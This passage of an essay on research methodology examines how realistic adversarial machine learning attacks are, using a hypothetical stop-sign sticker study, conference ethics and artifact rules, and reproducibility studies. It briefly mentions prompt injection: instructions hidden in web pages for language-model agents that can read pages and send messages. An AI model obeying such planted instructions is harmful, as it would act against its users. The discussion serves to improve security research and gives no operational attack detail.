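The fourth answer weakens the paper's claims the most. The authors tested one classifier and no cars, so they have to remove "self-driving cars" and "run stop signs" from the abstract and name the classifier and its version. A real car might use a different model, combine many video frames or have a map that already shows the stop sign.

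The 500 photographs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only five sets of stickers under nearly identical conditions. Even if every set fooled the classifier in most of its photographs, five successes out of five would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a method that works for only 55% of the sticker sets it produces.

Answering the last question requires a comparison. Suppose the researchers repeat the test with plain white stickers of the same size, and the classifier misreads 35% of the photographs. The careful design then adds 57 percentage points, and a vandal with no technical knowledge could already cause many errors. A carmaker might find the plain-sticker result more useful.

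The answer about motive also needs work, because an attacker could more easily knock the sign over. If the authors can't think of an attacker who would gain from leaving it standing, they can present the work as research on how classifiers fail.

Some answers make the threat look more serious. The attacker needs no account with the carmaker and sends no queries that the carmaker could detect. If the stickers also fooled other classifiers, the attacker wouldn't need the weights of the model in the car. Researchers could test this on open models without access to a car.

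A revised abstract might read: "Five sets of stickers, designed with full access to one open classifier, made it misread 92% of photographs of a stationary stop sign in daylight. Plain stickers made it misread 35%. We did not test a vehicle." The experiment is almost the same, but a journalist or regulator could no longer cite it as evidence about cars on the road.

### What conferences require

Conferences have introduced many rules in recent years, mostly about ethics and sharing research materials. Authors who submitted to USENIX Security 2026 had to share their code and data during review, not just after acceptance, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* says the conference will reject papers whose authors don't share these permanently, even after conditional acceptance. The conference allows exceptions for licenses, confidentiality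 agreements and dangerous material such as unpatched flaws, but expects authors to share everything else.

USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* require a committee to confirm that a paper's artifacts (its code, data and other materials) are available. Checks that the artifacts work and reproduce the results are optional.

The USENIX instructions for 2026 ask authors to address ethics by analyzing how their research affects the people with a stake in it, or to justify another approach. The ACM CCS template for 2026 has sections on open science and ethics and refers authors to the USENIX policy. It warns that institutional review board approval doesn't always show that research is ethical. USENIX still requires an open science appendix for 2027 but only recommends one on ethics.

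Of these rules, only the USENIX requirement on threat models deals directly with realism. In its 2026 call, USENIX also requires machine learning papers to be relevant to systems security more broadly, and tells authors to read a separate section of instructions to avoid rejection without review. But requiring authors to discuss practicality doesn't set a standard for how practical an attack has to be.

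SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, encourages realism through its choice of topics. The IEEE announcement for the 2026 conference lists "secure and safe machine learning in practice" alongside new attacks and defenses. NeurIPS has had a reproducibility checklist since 2019 and was the first leading AI conference to introduce one.

A reviewer who wants authors to narrow an exaggerated claim also needs a way to require the change. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* allows some authors to revise a paper before reviewers make a final decision. Most of the changes to the sticker paper could be made at that stage without repeating the experiment.

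### Did the rules change papers?

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that provided code rose from 13% to 69%, but much of the improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists or similar guidelines.

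The study tracked seven kinds of information at each conference, including code, data and hardware, and compared how quickly reporting improved before and after the new rules. Reporting improved faster after the rules in 15 of the 35 cases. Chance alone would produce about 17 or 18, so the study found no evidence that the rules helped overall.

The test may have missed some effects. By 2024, 91% of papers used open datasets, and a figure that high can't keep rising quickly. ICML introduced its checklist only in 2023, which left two years of data. At NeurIPS, which had the longest record after its checklist, improvement sped up for five of the seven kinds of information. That could easily be chance too, but it suggests the combined result may hide differences between conferences.

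Hardware was the clear exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that described it had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year and then rose by 11.7 points. Authors can describe their hardware in a sentence, while a realistic threat model requires much more effort, so checklists may work best when the right answer is easy to give.

Results from security conferences are mixed. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers 744 machine learning papers from the four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. About 60% came without code, and 56% of the artifacts provided failed to run. The share of papers with code didn't change significantly after conferences began introducing artifact committees in 2020, but only USENIX had one during the study, so this is weak evidence that committees don't work.

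In the study, artifacts that had passed a committee's checks were more likely to run than others. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) omits this result when it cites the study as showing no significant improvement in availability or functionality. Its stronger point is that most conferences check artifacts after accepting a paper, so a failed check can't affect the decision.

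How a committee works also seems to matter. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two smaller conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, which both created committees in 2017. At ACSAC, reviewers and authors spent a month fixing problems together, and checked artifacts were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than others. At WiSec, authors submitted their code and waited for the result. Checked artifacts there were somewhere between 18 points less likely and 27 points more likely to run, so it is unclear whether the checks helped. Even ACSAC's result may partly reflect which authors volunteered, since people with tidy code have less reason to avoid a check.

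These studies cover papers published up to 2024, so they can't show whether the USENIX rules for 2026 work. They also measure documentation and working code rather than the realism of the assumed attacker. Other people can run an attack successfully even if it assumes an unrealistic attacker, such as a nurse who has the detector's weights. To test the rule on threat models, someone would have to compare the attackers assumed in USENIX papers before and after the rule, and make the same comparison for a conference without one.

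### Ticking the boxes

Authors can satisfy a checklist without improving their work. Olszewski and colleagues found that one paper with a badge for available artifacts linked to an empty repository. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks, as good practice required, but not well enough. Authors could likewise meet a realism requirement by copying a standard paragraph about a "motivated adversary" into every paper.

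Reviewers can make this harder by comparing the answers with the abstract. Authors can easily answer yes when asked whether they considered practicality, but if they have to name the exact system they tested, a reviewer can see at once that it was a classifier and not a car. Evertz and colleagues say that their guidelines shouldn't become a fixed checklist, and the 2019 checklist opens with the instruction not to follow it mindlessly. Both leave a lot to the reviewer's judgment, which is scarce when conferences receive thousands of papers.

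Software might take over some of the routine work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) presents a toolkit and tests it on the papers Olszewski's and Arp's teams had examined by hand. Students could also help. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes a 2018 challenge in which most participants tried to reproduce ICLR submissions as a final project for a graduate course. In a similar project, students could test whether a published attack still works on a newer model or outside its original setting.

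### Attacks that nobody has used yet

A strict rule on realism could block early warnings. If conferences had accepted only attacks that criminals already used, they might have rejected the first work on hiding instructions for language models in web pages, a technique criminals have since adopted. Reviewers' guesses about which attacks are practical can also go out of date within a year or two, especially when companies give language models access to email and money.

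The USENIX rule avoids part of this problem because it calls for a discussion of practicality, not a documented attack. Authors who describe a future threat could say what would have to change before anyone used it. For hidden instructions, the change might be that agents can both read web pages and send messages. Readers could then watch for that change, which would make the warning useful before any crime occurred.

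### Claims about closed systems

Reviewers often can't check a claim about a company's product. They don't know what happens to an input before it reaches the model, and the company may replace the model before they read the paper. Strict realism requirements could therefore reward authors for confident claims about systems that nobody else can inspect.

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, are one way to confirm such claims. A company that accepts a report confirms that the flaw existed in its product, and a reviewer could treat that acceptance as evidence. But the company decides which flaws qualify and may ask the researcher to keep quiet. A payment also doesn't show that a criminal would use the flaw.

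Apruzzese and colleagues also want companies to share descriptions of their systems, which would help with more papers. A company could publish a diagram showing which checks come before the model, what a sender sees after a failed attempt, and whether repeated failures lead to a ban. Reviewers could compare each paper's assumptions with the diagram. The company could leave out the exact limits, though even a rough description would help attackers a little.

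If no description exists, authors can make conditional claims. They could report how many queries an attack needs if the service returns a score, how many it needs if the service returns only a label, and how often it works if the attacker gets a single attempt. Reviewers can check all three numbers on an open model, and the company knows which of them applies to its product.
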